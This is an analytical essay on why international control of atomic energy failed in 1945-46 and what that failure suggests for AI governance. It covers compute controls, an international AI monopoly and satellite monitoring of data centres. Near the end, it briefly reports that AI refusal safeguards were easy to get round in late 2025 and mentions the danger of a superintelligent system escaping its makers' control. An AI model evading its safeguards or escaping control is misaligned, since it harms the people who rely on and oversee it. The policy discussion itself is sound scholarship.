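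### Bush's stages and the Moscow conference

Byrnes asked Bush for a plan before the November meeting with Attlee and King. In Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, Bush's proposal began with free access for scientists to basic research and a United Nations agency to spread scientific information. The next stage was a UN inspection system. Countries would gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret industrial know-how, and would promise to use this information only for commercial purposes. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

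Chace criticises Bush's approach as technical and says it let Byrnes avoid finding out what the Soviets were willing to negotiate. The criticism is fair, but Bush's first stage would have been a useful test. If the Soviets had refused to let foreign scientists into their university laboratories, they would probably have kept inspectors out of their bomb factories too, and Washington would have learned this without giving up anything important. The Soviets could have seen whether the Americans kept their side of the bargain while opening very little themselves.

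In December a State Department committee led by Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned Bush's plan into a draft for the Moscow conference. Its main change was to let one stage begin before the previous one was complete. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Byrnes presented this plan to the Soviets, but the American minutes suggest that the negotiators discussed a much narrower proposal for a UN commission that would study the subject.

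Byrnes handed round his paper on 18 December, at the end of a session of more than three hours that was mainly about peace treaties. Molotov asked whether anyone had already published it, and the meeting ended, according to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Third Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945). In *Addison to Commonwealth Government*, Addison (1945) told the other Commonwealth governments that the commission would have answered to the General Assembly under the original American proposal.

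On 22 December Molotov accepted the commission but asked to put it under the Security Council. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) contains the text of his amendments, which dealt with who would direct the commission, receive its reports and approve its rules. None concerned inspection, bombs or the exchange of information.

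The next day, the ministers argued over whether the commission should work "under the direction" of the Council. The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) records that Byrnes agreed the commission should report to the Council but objected to that phrase, because he feared the commission might be unable to act without orders. Molotov repeatedly answered that the Council was responsible for security and that security was the main issue. Bevin said that many people in Britain wanted the commission to answer only to the Assembly, because atomic energy was also an industrial matter. He suggested letting the Council send instructions on matters affecting security. Byrnes accepted this, but Molotov wanted time to consider it, so they postponed the question. The resolution that the General Assembly passed in January was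 close to Bevin's compromise.

Molotov argued at length about control of the commission, although Conant, who attended the conference as Byrnes's scientific adviser, wrote to Bush that the Russians "didn't argue or talk back". The larger questions did not come up, so Molotov's cooperation at Moscow is poor evidence that Stalin was open to international control. Molotov had accepted only a commission on which the Soviet Union would have a seat and whose work it could block in the Council.

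The flexible stages also seem to have been dropped. On 20 December the American delegation added a paragraph on stages to its proposal. Byrnes explained that it came from the November declaration by Truman, Attlee and King, which required each stage to be completed successfully before the next began. Cohen and Pasvolsky had tried to loosen this strict sequence. Their version might have been fairer to the Soviet Union, but there is no sign in the minutes that Molotov had to respond to it.

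### Smaller bargains

Stimson's halt to production was already a smaller bargain than the Baruch Plan, since it required no international authority. In November 1945 Bush and Groves, two of Byrnes's advisers, tentatively suggested an even smaller step in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. While the talks went on, the United States would continue making the explosive material but announce that it would not assemble this into bombs. It would store the material as metal bars, for later use in power stations, and invite international inspectors to look at it once a working inspection system existed.

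Bush and Groves thought the plan's only disadvantage was that the United States would need time to prepare before it could use the material in bombs. They asked for nothing in return. Groves's support is surprising given how strongly he believed in American atomic supremacy, but the plan would have kept the factories running and the stockpile of material growing. For the same reasons, it would have offered Stalin limited reassurance. Until the inspectors arrived, he would have had only Truman's word, and the Americans could have turned the material into bombs faster than he could have built a plant. The plan was still a better first gesture than anything Washington actually offered, but Truman, Attlee and King left it out of their declaration that month.

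A promise not to use the bomb would have been simpler. Stimson proposed one that allowed use if all three governments agreed, and Gromyko proposed an absolute one in June 1946. Such a promise needs no inspectors, because any violation would be obvious. By itself, it would not have stopped the Soviet project. Governments had made a similar promise about poison gas in 1925, and many kept stocks in case an enemy broke it. Stimson thought the bomb was too revolutionary to handle the way they had handled gas.

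The American armed forces objected on more practical grounds, because they were counting on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. A promise not to use it would have taken away most of its value to them. Later American governments would not even rule out using nuclear weapons first. Stalin had no bombs yet, so he would have given up almost nothing by making the pledge, which is one reason he could offer it so easily.

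Another limited agreement became possible after the first Soviet test, when the two countries could have agreed not to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who were advising the American Atomic Energy Commission, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test from outside the country where it took place, so the pledge would not depend on inspectors. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue and did not make the offer. In 1952 Bush urged the government to postpone its first full test of a hydrogen bomb and seek an agreement against such tests, but the test went ahead that November.

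This proposal avoided several of the problems of 1945. Neither country yet had a hydrogen bomb, so a halt would not have preserved an American monopoly, and both would have kept their atomic bombs. Whether Stalin would have agreed is unknown. Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the late 1940s, and American scientists could not have detected work that stopped short of a test.

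### What governments agreed later

Stimson believed that the American lead was "a most potent lever" for getting Soviet agreement. Military planners made a similar argument in a 1946 paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, since published by the State Department. They expected American preeminence to wane and wanted the United States to do everything possible before other countries had atomic weapons. On this reasoning, the best time for an agreement was during the American monopoly, but all the major nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow came after it ended.

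The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The Soviet government at first wanted a pledge against the use of nuclear weapons before it would discuss the agency, much as Gromyko had wanted a ban before controls, but it dropped this condition in 1954. The agency helps countries use atomic energy peacefully, and its inspectors check that they do not divert the material and equipment under its supervision to military purposes. It was much weaker than the Atomic Development Authority would have been, because it did not own the world's uranium mines or run its enrichment plants, and it placed no limit on the American and Soviet arsenals.

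In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, which can be hard to tell from earthquakes. The Soviet government offered two or three inspections a year on its territory, while the Americans wanted at least seven. The two sides could not agree on a number, even though both already had hundreds of weapons or more and the inspectors would have been looking for traces of an explosion, not for bomb factories. They agreed to ban only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's borders.

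The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which advocates of an AI agreement often cite as a model, set different rules for two groups of countries. Those that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors to their peaceful plants. The Soviet Union and the United States wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty let them do so without opening their own weapons plants to inspection.

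| Proposal or agreement | Could the Soviet Union have its own bombs? | Inspectors in the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson's approach, 1945 | No | Not mentioned |
| Bush's plan, 1945 | No | Yes |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Yes, and an international staff running the dangerous plants |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Yes | Only where the Soviet government agreed to them |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | None |
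| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | None required |

The later agreements do not show that the two governments overlooked an easy bargain in 1946. A non-proliferation treaty signed that year would have made the American monopoly permanent. A test ban would have stopped Stalin from testing a bomb after the Americans had tested theirs, and the United States did not have a working system for detecting distant explosions until about 1949. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, would have been less threatening to Stalin, but no country had an atomic power station for it to supervise. Congress also did not relax its 1946 ban on exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until 1954.

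Later, it became possible to agree to live with nuclear weapons and keep them from spreading. Governments never again came close to doing without them, which had been the aim in 1946. The later agreements became possible only after the Soviet Union had its own bombs, because its leaders could then sign a treaty without agreeing to remain defenceless against American ones. Small violations also mattered less once both sides had large arsenals.

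Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union did not at first require rough parity in nuclear weapons. In 1957 the United States had about 5,500 warheads and the Soviet Union about 650, and in 1963 they had roughly 28,000 and 4,000. The Soviet Union needed enough weapons to make an American attack too dangerous, which it achieved long before it matched the American total. Near equality mattered more for limits on the weapons themselves, because neither government wanted a treaty that kept it in an inferior position. The first such limits, on missiles, came in 1972.

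The effect of Soviet weapons is also hard to separate from other changes. Stalin died in 1953. By 1963 the public was pressing strongly for an end to radioactive fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both governments. If Stalin had been the main obstacle, a weaker agreement might have become possible after his death even without a large Soviet arsenal.

But his successors maintained Soviet secrecy, and in 1955 they turned down Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other photograph its territory from the air. American satellites began taking such pictures in 1960 without Soviet permission, and by 1972 each side could count the other's missile launchers from space. The Soviet government could therefore accept limits on its missiles without admitting inspectors.

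## How strong is the verdict that failure was inevitable?

The later nuclear agreements left the United States and the Soviet Union with their bombs, which fits the common view that the 1946 attempt was bound to fail. The evidence that failure was inevitable is very strong for the plan Baruch presented, and fairly strong for any treaty that would have stopped Stalin's bomb project. It is weaker for more limited agreements, partly because the usual list of causes includes some of the same fears twice.

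### The case that failure was overdetermined

Zaidi and Dafoe concluded in 2021 that the failure was "overdetermined", which means that several causes were each enough to produce it. If two marksmen shoot a man through the heart at the same moment, he would have died even if one of them had missed. On this view, a better American negotiator or a fairer order of stages would not have saved the treaty, because something else would have stopped it. They give five groups of reasons:

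- Any order of stages favoured one side, and inspection thorough enough for Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence.
- Many American officials wanted the bomb for defence or bargaining and did not worry enough about an arms race.
- Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors.
- Disputes over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran were destroying what trust there was.
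- American policymaking was confused.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. They add that a signed treaty might soon have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and a change in domestic politics could have led either country to leave.

Some of these causes made agreement harder without being enough to prevent it. Governments often reach treaties despite confused policymaking. The disputes in Europe did not stop Molotov and Byrnes from negotiating peace treaties with Germany's former allies in the same months. Only three obstacles could each plausibly have prevented a treaty by itself: the American refusal to give up the bomb before controls were working, Stalin's determination to have one, and the lack of a transition safe for both countries.

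Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that the episode is a single case, in which one large shock to how leaders made decisions could have changed the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with overdetermination, because if one shock could have changed the result, the causes must have had something in common.

### Were the causes separate?

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves call the causes "interrelated" and think the strategic obstacles tended to produce both the confusion and the lack of support. The two governments' refusals reinforced each other. As OSTI notes, Washington held on to the bomb partly out of fear of the Soviet army. The American bomb in turn gave Stalin more reason to want his own and to hide his factories.

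Suppose a treaty needed three things: an American offer to give up the bomb early enough, Stalin's consent, and a transition safe for both sides. If their chances were 30, 20 and 30 per cent (figures invented for illustration) and independent of one another, the chance of getting all three would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8 per cent.

Now suppose there was a 10 per cent chance of some change, such as much greater trust, that would have secured all three. If their separate chances are still 30, 20 and 30 per cent overall, they must be about 22, 11 and 22 per cent without that change. The chance of getting all three without it is then only about half a per cent, so the total chance of a treaty is about 10.5 per cent.

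| How the three conditions are related | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8% |
| One change, with a 10% chance, would secure all three | 10.5% |
| They coincide as often as possible | 20% |
| Two of them can never hold together | 0% |

Each condition has the same probability in every row, so studying the conditions one at a time could not show which row is right. Failure is the most likely outcome in all four rows, but it is inevitable only where a treaty has no chance, not where it has a 10 per cent chance.

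Greater trust would clearly have helped with two of the conditions. Truman could have offered to stop making bombs earlier, and both countries could have accepted a wider range of inspection terms, because the Americans would have needed to see less and the Soviets would have feared exposure less. It is much less clear that trust would have changed Stalin's mind. If he kept foreigners out because his rule depended on secrecy, he would have done so however much he trusted Truman. His refusal is therefore the best candidate for a cause independent of distrust, and the claim that failure was overdetermined depends heavily on it.

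### How different would history have had to be?

Zaidi and Dafoe list several "distant counterfactuals", large changes that might have made international control possible. The Soviet Union might have settled for a junior position in the world. The Soviet Union and the United States might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, because the Soviets were less expansionist or the Americans more accepting of their expansion. The two countries might have been equal in conventional and atomic forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Their leaders might have been far more worried about the long-term dangers of an arms race. Or the United States might have stopped the Soviet project by force or threats.

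Some of these changes would have required a much smaller departure from history than others. Military equality in 1946 would have required a different war, but the first change might have required only Stalin's death. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course" towards the United States. Stalin was in his sixties, so his death would not have been remarkable, and it could have weakened several of the obstacles at once.

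Even if Stalin had died earlier, there might still have been no atomic agreement. Beria, who ran the bomb project, would have been one of the most powerful men left in Moscow. A more accommodating government could have compromised over Germany or Iran and still built the bomb. When Stalin did die, in 1953, his successors softened some Soviet positions but kept the country closed to inspectors.

More farsighted leadership was also partly achievable. Most American policymakers did not look more than about a decade ahead, and many were sure the United States could keep its lead for that long. Some, including the diplomat George Kennan, thought that diplomacy, conflict or even a Soviet collapse might slow the Soviet project. The physicist Edward Teller believed the United States could build a far more powerful bomb. But Bush and Conant had given a much better forecast in 1944, so Truman could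 have looked further ahead with different advisers, without extraordinary foresight of his own.

Both governments had to be worried about the bomb to agree on international control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin does not seem to have feared its destructive power or an arms race. He thought he could catch up, or compensate with a larger army. A more worried American government might have made him a better offer, but he would have been under no more pressure to accept it.

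### Threatening war

Coercion is the strangest item on the list, because an American attack on the Soviet project would have replaced international control instead of bringing it about. But a threat of attack might have led Moscow to sign an agreement. George Eliot, a military analyst, suggested in *If Russia Strikes* (1949) that the United States tell Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic plants. In 1947, the political scientist James Burnham had called for subversion to destroy the Soviet state and, if that failed, air strikes on military targets. Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay also argued for using force during the American atomic monopoly.

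The best-known advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War. In October 1945, eight months before Baruch's speech, he proposed an American-led confederation that would press the Soviet Union to join. Russell wrote that if it refused after being given time to consider, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". He later applied the same reasoning to the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan.

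People still disagree about what Russell meant. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, Blitz (2002) argues that Russell advocated a conditional threat rather than a preventive war, and hoped the threat would prevent a war. Blitz compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession. The mathematician John von Neumann, by contrast, reportedly asked why the United States should wait until tomorrow to bomb the Soviets.

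Nigel Lawson, later a British chancellor, was in the audience as a schoolboy when Russell spoke at Westminster School in 1948. He remembered Russell plainly calling for an atomic attack before the Soviets had the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Russell had made the attack conditional on "the present aggressive Russian policy" continuing. Lawson answered that Russell had expected it to continue. Russell weakened his own defenders' case in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war. According to The Spectator (1996), he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Blitz thinks Russell was by then misdescribing his earlier position.

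The distinction matters because only a conditional threat could have led to an agreement. But it would have been a weak threat. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and its planners struggled to choose Soviet targets because they had so little intelligence. They also had to expect the Soviet army to occupy Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could put the Kremlin in a position where yielding would be too damaging, even if common sense favoured it. A government that signed only to avoid being bombed would also have had strong reason to build a bomb in secret.

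The possibility of preventive war also bears on whether the causes of failure were separate. Zaidi and Dafoe think that confidence in a long American lead reduced the demand for an attack. If Truman had accepted the forecast of a Soviet bomb within four years, he would have had a stronger reason to bargain, but the generals would have had a stronger reason to strike. NSC-68, a major American policy paper, rejected preventive war in April 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb.

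In a passage that Blitz quotes, Albert Einstein favoured inviting the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it declined, setting up a security organisation without it while still trying to persuade it to join. The ten countries that supported Baruch's report could have attempted something similar for atomic energy. This might have slowed the spread of the bomb to Britain and France, but the Soviet project would have continued, and the United States would hardly have disarmed in the meantime.

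### Was there a missed opportunity?

The political scientist Deborah Welch Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International-Relations*, defined a missed opportunity for agreement as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties "preferred or would have preferred to nonagreement". Nobody has to have proposed the alternative at the time, but it has to suit both parties, so showing that one government behaved badly is not enough to show that an opportunity was missed.

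Larson argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because their leaders misjudge each other's motives. Applying this argument requires specifying what the leaders are assumed to know. Suppose Stalin would have liked a treaty that Truman was certain to carry out, but wrongly expected Truman to cheat. He would have refused to sign a treaty that both sides preferred to none, and Larson would count that as a missed opportunity. If Truman really would have walked out halfway, Stalin's distrust was correct and no opportunity was missed.

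Stalin would have had reason to reject the plan of June 1946 even if he had been certain that Truman would complete every stage. It would have left him without a bomb, with an international staff running his atomic plants and a Western majority able to punish him. Everything known about his aims suggests that he preferred no agreement to this one.

Stimson's approach of September 1945 is harder to judge. Stimson and Patterson preferred it to no agreement, but Truman never had to choose between the two. Zaidi and Dafoe call Stimson's idea of a covenant between the great powers "ill thought-out". Its main terms were never worked out, so nobody can say whether Stalin would have preferred it to no agreement. At most, it was a missed chance to learn what he wanted.

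A smaller bargain, limited to exchanging basic science, passes Larson's test more easily. Truman, Attlee and King had offered such an exchange, and Gromyko later proposed a committee on the subject. Stalin had a selfish reason to agree because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he saw scientific exchange as a way to extract what he could from the Americans. For a few months, before the spy scandal made sharing science unpopular in Washington, both governments probably preferred an exchange to nothing. By Larson's definition this was a missed opportunity, but the exchange would not have prevented any bombs from being built. Her test therefore needs to be supplemented by asking how much an agreement would have achieved.

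The main value of Bush's staged plan might have been to build trust. Larson thinks leaders can overcome distrust through a series of small agreements that test the other side at little risk, or through unilateral concessions that are part of a consistent policy. Bush's first stage would have been such a test, and the pause in assembling bombs that he and Groves suggested would have been such a concession. Washington tried neither. Both carried little risk, so the failure to try them is the best ground for criticising American policy in late 1945. But they would have led to a larger treaty only if the real obstacle was Stalin's distrust rather than his wish for a bomb.

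Larson's own cases come after the Baruch Plan. *Anatomy of Mistrust* examines five possible turning points at which Soviet and American goals were often complementary, according to a summary from Menrva Books. The first is the two years after Stalin's death.

A bargain from the 1960s passes the test with higher stakes. The United States was planning a nuclear-armed force that its NATO allies would share, and the Soviet Union feared this would bring West Germany closer to having the bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments reached an understanding between 1964 and 1966 that kept NATO's existing nuclear arrangements and denied West Germany an independent nuclear force. This opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each side got something it clearly wanted, and neither gave up its own bombs. Nobody has identified a comparable bargain for 1946.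 The closest is Chace's suggestion of a fixed number of bombs for each great power.

### How the archives changed the argument

Until the late 1980s, historians could say little about Soviet thinking with confidence. The Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994) explains that earlier studies of Soviet nuclear policy relied mainly on American government data, Soviet leaders' statements and Soviet military publications. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that he became dissatisfied with official statements and "very opaque military literature". He began studying Soviet physics of the 1920s and 1930s because he could find material on it.

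Historians had little evidence from Moscow but could study American decisions in detail, so they naturally looked there for the causes of failure. The foreword to Wu's 1972 study presented these causes as likely to help Americans prepare for the next round of arms talks. That made sense if better diplomacy could have improved the outcome. The revisionists went further and blamed Washington for the failure.

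When Soviet material became available, specialists turned their attention to Stalin, and most became more pessimistic. Books by Holloway (1994), Zubok and Pleshakov (1996) and Gaddis (1997) made it harder to believe that different American terms would have been enough. Craig and Radchenko were blunter in 2008. According to Yana Skorobogatov's review in *Not Even Past* (2011), they put the chances of international control at "slim to none", because the United States and the Soviet Union would both have had to give up their bombs and part of their sovereignty to a body resembling an all-powerful state. This is a strong argument against the Authority, but it doesn't apply to agreements that needed no such body.

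The pessimistic view predates the archival evidence. In the 1980s, Hugh Thomas concluded in a history of 1945 and 1946 that Stalin and communism "needed an enemy", according to The New York Review of Books. He also doubted that the Western governments could have been much friendlier or much firmer than they were. The archival evidence did not persuade everyone. A later review in the same magazine describes Frank Costigliola's argument that the Cold War might have been avoided if Roosevelt had lived longer. Craig and Radchenko disagree. They think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

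The new documents also contain less about atomic control than the change of opinion might suggest. They contain a lot about the bomb project and Stalin's methods, but much less about what he would have accepted. He paid close attention to the wording of Soviet proposals, but he could have done so whether he had firmly decided to refuse or had never seriously considered the question. Historians who call failure inevitable rely mostly on Stalin's general character and the priority he gave to the bomb. These are good reasons to expect a refusal, but they are not direct evidence that he had decided on one.

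Few historians now think Stalin would have signed the Baruch Plan. Historians still disagree about whether his determination to build a bomb depended on what the Americans did. A Soviet paper from late 1945 or 1946 on what to do if the United States stopped making bombs would help to settle this. If Stalin's advisers wrote that the Soviet project should go ahead regardless, and he agreed, his refusal was an independent cause of the plan's failure that better American policy could not have removed. If he was prepared to slow the project in return, his refusal depended partly on American policy, and a treaty was more likely than most historians now believe. An equivalent American paper, in which Truman told Byrnes or Baruch how much they could concede, would show whether Washington could have taken that chance.

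## Does the comparison with AI hold?

People who want governments to control artificial intelligence (AI) often look to the atomic negotiations of the 1940s for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then added titles from the reference lists. She left out works that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

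Hatz sorted the works into four groups: the early years of a powerful technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The Baruch Plan comes up mainly in the first. Critics object that AI and nuclear technology are too different for such comparisons to be useful. Hatz answers that most authors do not need the two to be closely alike. They borrow ideas such as deterrence to describe rivalry precisely, look for policies that failed, or cite old proposals to show that ambitious ones deserve consideration. A difference can also be informative if it explains why a policy that worked for uranium would not work for software.

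This fairly describes how the authors use the comparison, but it does not show that their lessons are right. Hatz selected works whose authors already found nuclear history instructive. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if whatever defeated the plan is present again, and historians still disagree about what that was.

### Opposite lessons from one failure

Zaidi and Dafoe drew the partly hopeful lesson that, in the right circumstances, governments may seriously discuss proposals that would normally look naive or extreme, and even adopt them as official policy. The American government did so in 1946. But Truman endorsed the plan before he had to give anything up, and the Senate never had to vote on a treaty. The case shows that radical international control can become one government's opening offer, which is less than the plan's admirers sometimes suggest.

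In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that governments should reconsider the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Under their "International Monopoly", a single organisation would control the most advanced AI. They think this would require less invasive monitoring than checking what every country does with its own systems, though it might erode national sovereignty. The report's consultants reasoned similarly about uranium mines in 1946, although their proposed Authority would still have needed geologists to search for hidden ones.

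Emery-Xu and his co-authors think it is too soon to choose among a monopoly, a system of inspected limits, and an expanded version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with rules on how countries use AI. They also found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That counts against any ambitious agreement on AI, including a monopoly.

A campaign group calling for international control of AI has named itself the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI. The name is an odd choice, since most of what advocates admire in the plan came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

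Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance, Hatz reports. They argue that rivals will likewise see an AI agreement as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, they say. They think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and see a benefit in restraint.

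Boudreaux and his colleagues are probably right that a locked-in lead would put off a rival, but Stalin's secrecy and his bomb project might have led him to refuse a fairer plan too. Their view doesn't really contradict Zaidi and Dafoe, who were writing about what a leading country might propose rather than what the other side would accept.

Campaigners and essayists draw other lessons. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit humanity. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a limited agency with specific targets may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The version of this essay on the forum LessWrong, *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, opens with a government that is a few years ahead of its rivals and offers to put a dangerous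 technology under international authority, but its biggest rival blocks the proposal in the Security Council. The parallel with an AI pause is striking partly because the opening omits that the Americans would have kept their bombs until the plan's last stage. The Soviet veto also came only in 1948.

The best-known nuclear model for AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, which inspects other people's plants and is weaker than the body Baruch proposed. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three founders of OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the agency in 2023 for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea.

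The legal scholar Simon Chesterman had examined an agency on this model two years earlier and, in Hatz's account, doubted it for two reasons. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and lock it up, whereas AI software is spread widely and changes quickly. Governments also agreed after Hiroshima that the bomb was dangerous, and they have no such agreement about AI. A further problem is that the nuclear agency's inspections have mostly constrained regional powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers, which an AI agreement would most need to bind, have never submitted to anything as invasive.

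### Companies, customers and danger

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves listed the differences between AI and early nuclear technology, the first of which is ownership. Truman could offer to hand over Oak Ridge and Hanford because his government owned them. Private companies do most of the work on AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expected them to keep advancing the science whatever governments did. An American president who wanted to make Baruch's offer today would first have to gain control of these companies, which would have much more to lose than the mining firms that persuaded Baruch to let them keep running uranium mines.

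AI is also already a major commercial technology, so a halt would immediately hurt businesses and their customers, whereas ordinary people would have lost almost nothing from restrictions on atomic energy in 1946. But an AI agreement could offer poorer or less advanced countries benefits that already exist, which Baruch could not do.

Wide civilian use of AI brings back the problem that denaturing was supposed to solve, which is how to allow useful applications without also allowing dangerous ones. AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that these refusals were still fairly easy to get round in late 2025. The safeguards therefore resemble denatured plutonium as the bomb scientists described it in April 1946, because they give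 some protection but not enough for a treaty to rely on.

The danger of atomic weapons was easier to see in 1946 than the danger of AI is now. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that the risk of AI accidents can seem subtle, dependent on theory, or fantastic, while everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Still, in a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

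This difference is easy to overstate, because Stalin knew about Hiroshima and responded by ordering a bomb. The destruction frightened people but also made the weapon more attractive. A disaster caused by AI might likewise frighten governments and make them want the technology more.

The nature of the danger may matter more. The main danger to a country that owned an atomic bomb was that an enemy would use one too. A superintelligent system that escaped its makers' control would threaten the country that built it as well as everyone else. If both governments believed this, neither would want to win the race, and each would have less reason to expect the other to cheat. Few of the fears of 1946 were shared in this way. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not decide who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who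 inspects military sites. Two governments that both feared losing control of AI could still fail to agree on those points.

Some of the differences make agreement easier now. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the interests of the great powers in 2021 were less completely opposed than those of the United States and the Soviet Union had been, and that the powers knew much more about each other. Other differences they listed are out of date. They described AI as far more open than wartime atomic research, but by 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* was warning that companies were racing each other in secret.

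### Does the advantage ever level off?

Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack, it gains less and less from adding more. This limit helped the superpowers sign treaties while their arsenals were still unequal. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious limit of this kind for AI. If each improvement in AI brings further military and economic advantages, a country that is behind can never be sure it has enough.

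AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related objection, that the strategic value of AI is continuous, whereas getting a first nuclear weapon is a sharp break. This difference could make an AI agreement easier to enforce. In 1946 a single hidden bomb could have been decisive after everyone else had disarmed, so the treaty had to detect almost every violation. If AI power grows gradually, a small violation brings a small gain, and a treaty can tolerate imperfect inspection. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly, as some researchers expect, a small lead could become overwhelming in months, and the problem of 1946 would return in a worse form.

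Some strategists would create the missing limit deliberately. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries deter each other from trying to dominate by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. Each country would then be vulnerable however far ahead it was. It is much less certain than it was with missiles that governments would believe the threats, or that they could tell an attempt at dominance from ordinary commercial progress.

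### Chips as the new uranium

The planners of 1946 tried to control the bomb through its ore and factories, and many AI proposals would control AI through compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run models. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that this lets governments control hardware in a way they cannot control data or algorithms. They also describe where the comparison with uranium fails. Chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect. And once someone has trained a model, people can copy its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as a computer file, which they cannot do with a bomb.

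Better algorithms also make existing chips more effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take a hundredth as many in a little over four years. To have the same effect, a limit on training would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary office computers.

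The requirements for enriching uranium also changed. The consultants expected a secret enrichment plant to be detectable by its enormous use of electricity, but later plants, which spun the gas in centrifuges, needed far less. That change took decades, however, and the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb did not fall by two-thirds every year.

Inspectors of AI would have one large advantage because the main sites are hard to hide. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. Outsiders can also learn a lot about these sites without permission. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye bought satellite photographs of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia and worked out how much power the buildings could use from the size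 and number of the cooling units on the roofs. Blurred fans in one image suggested that the machines were running. American planners in 1946 had nothing comparable for the plants in the Urals.

The method is much better at finding a data centre than at counting what is inside. Cottier and Bye estimated that the site had computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. A treaty that limited chips would need inspectors in the building, and they might learn about the models and the secret work running on the machines. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would be especially serious for cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once a rival knows about them. The inspectors would not, however, be revealing the site's location to bombers, which was the worst part of the transparency-security trade-off for Stalin.

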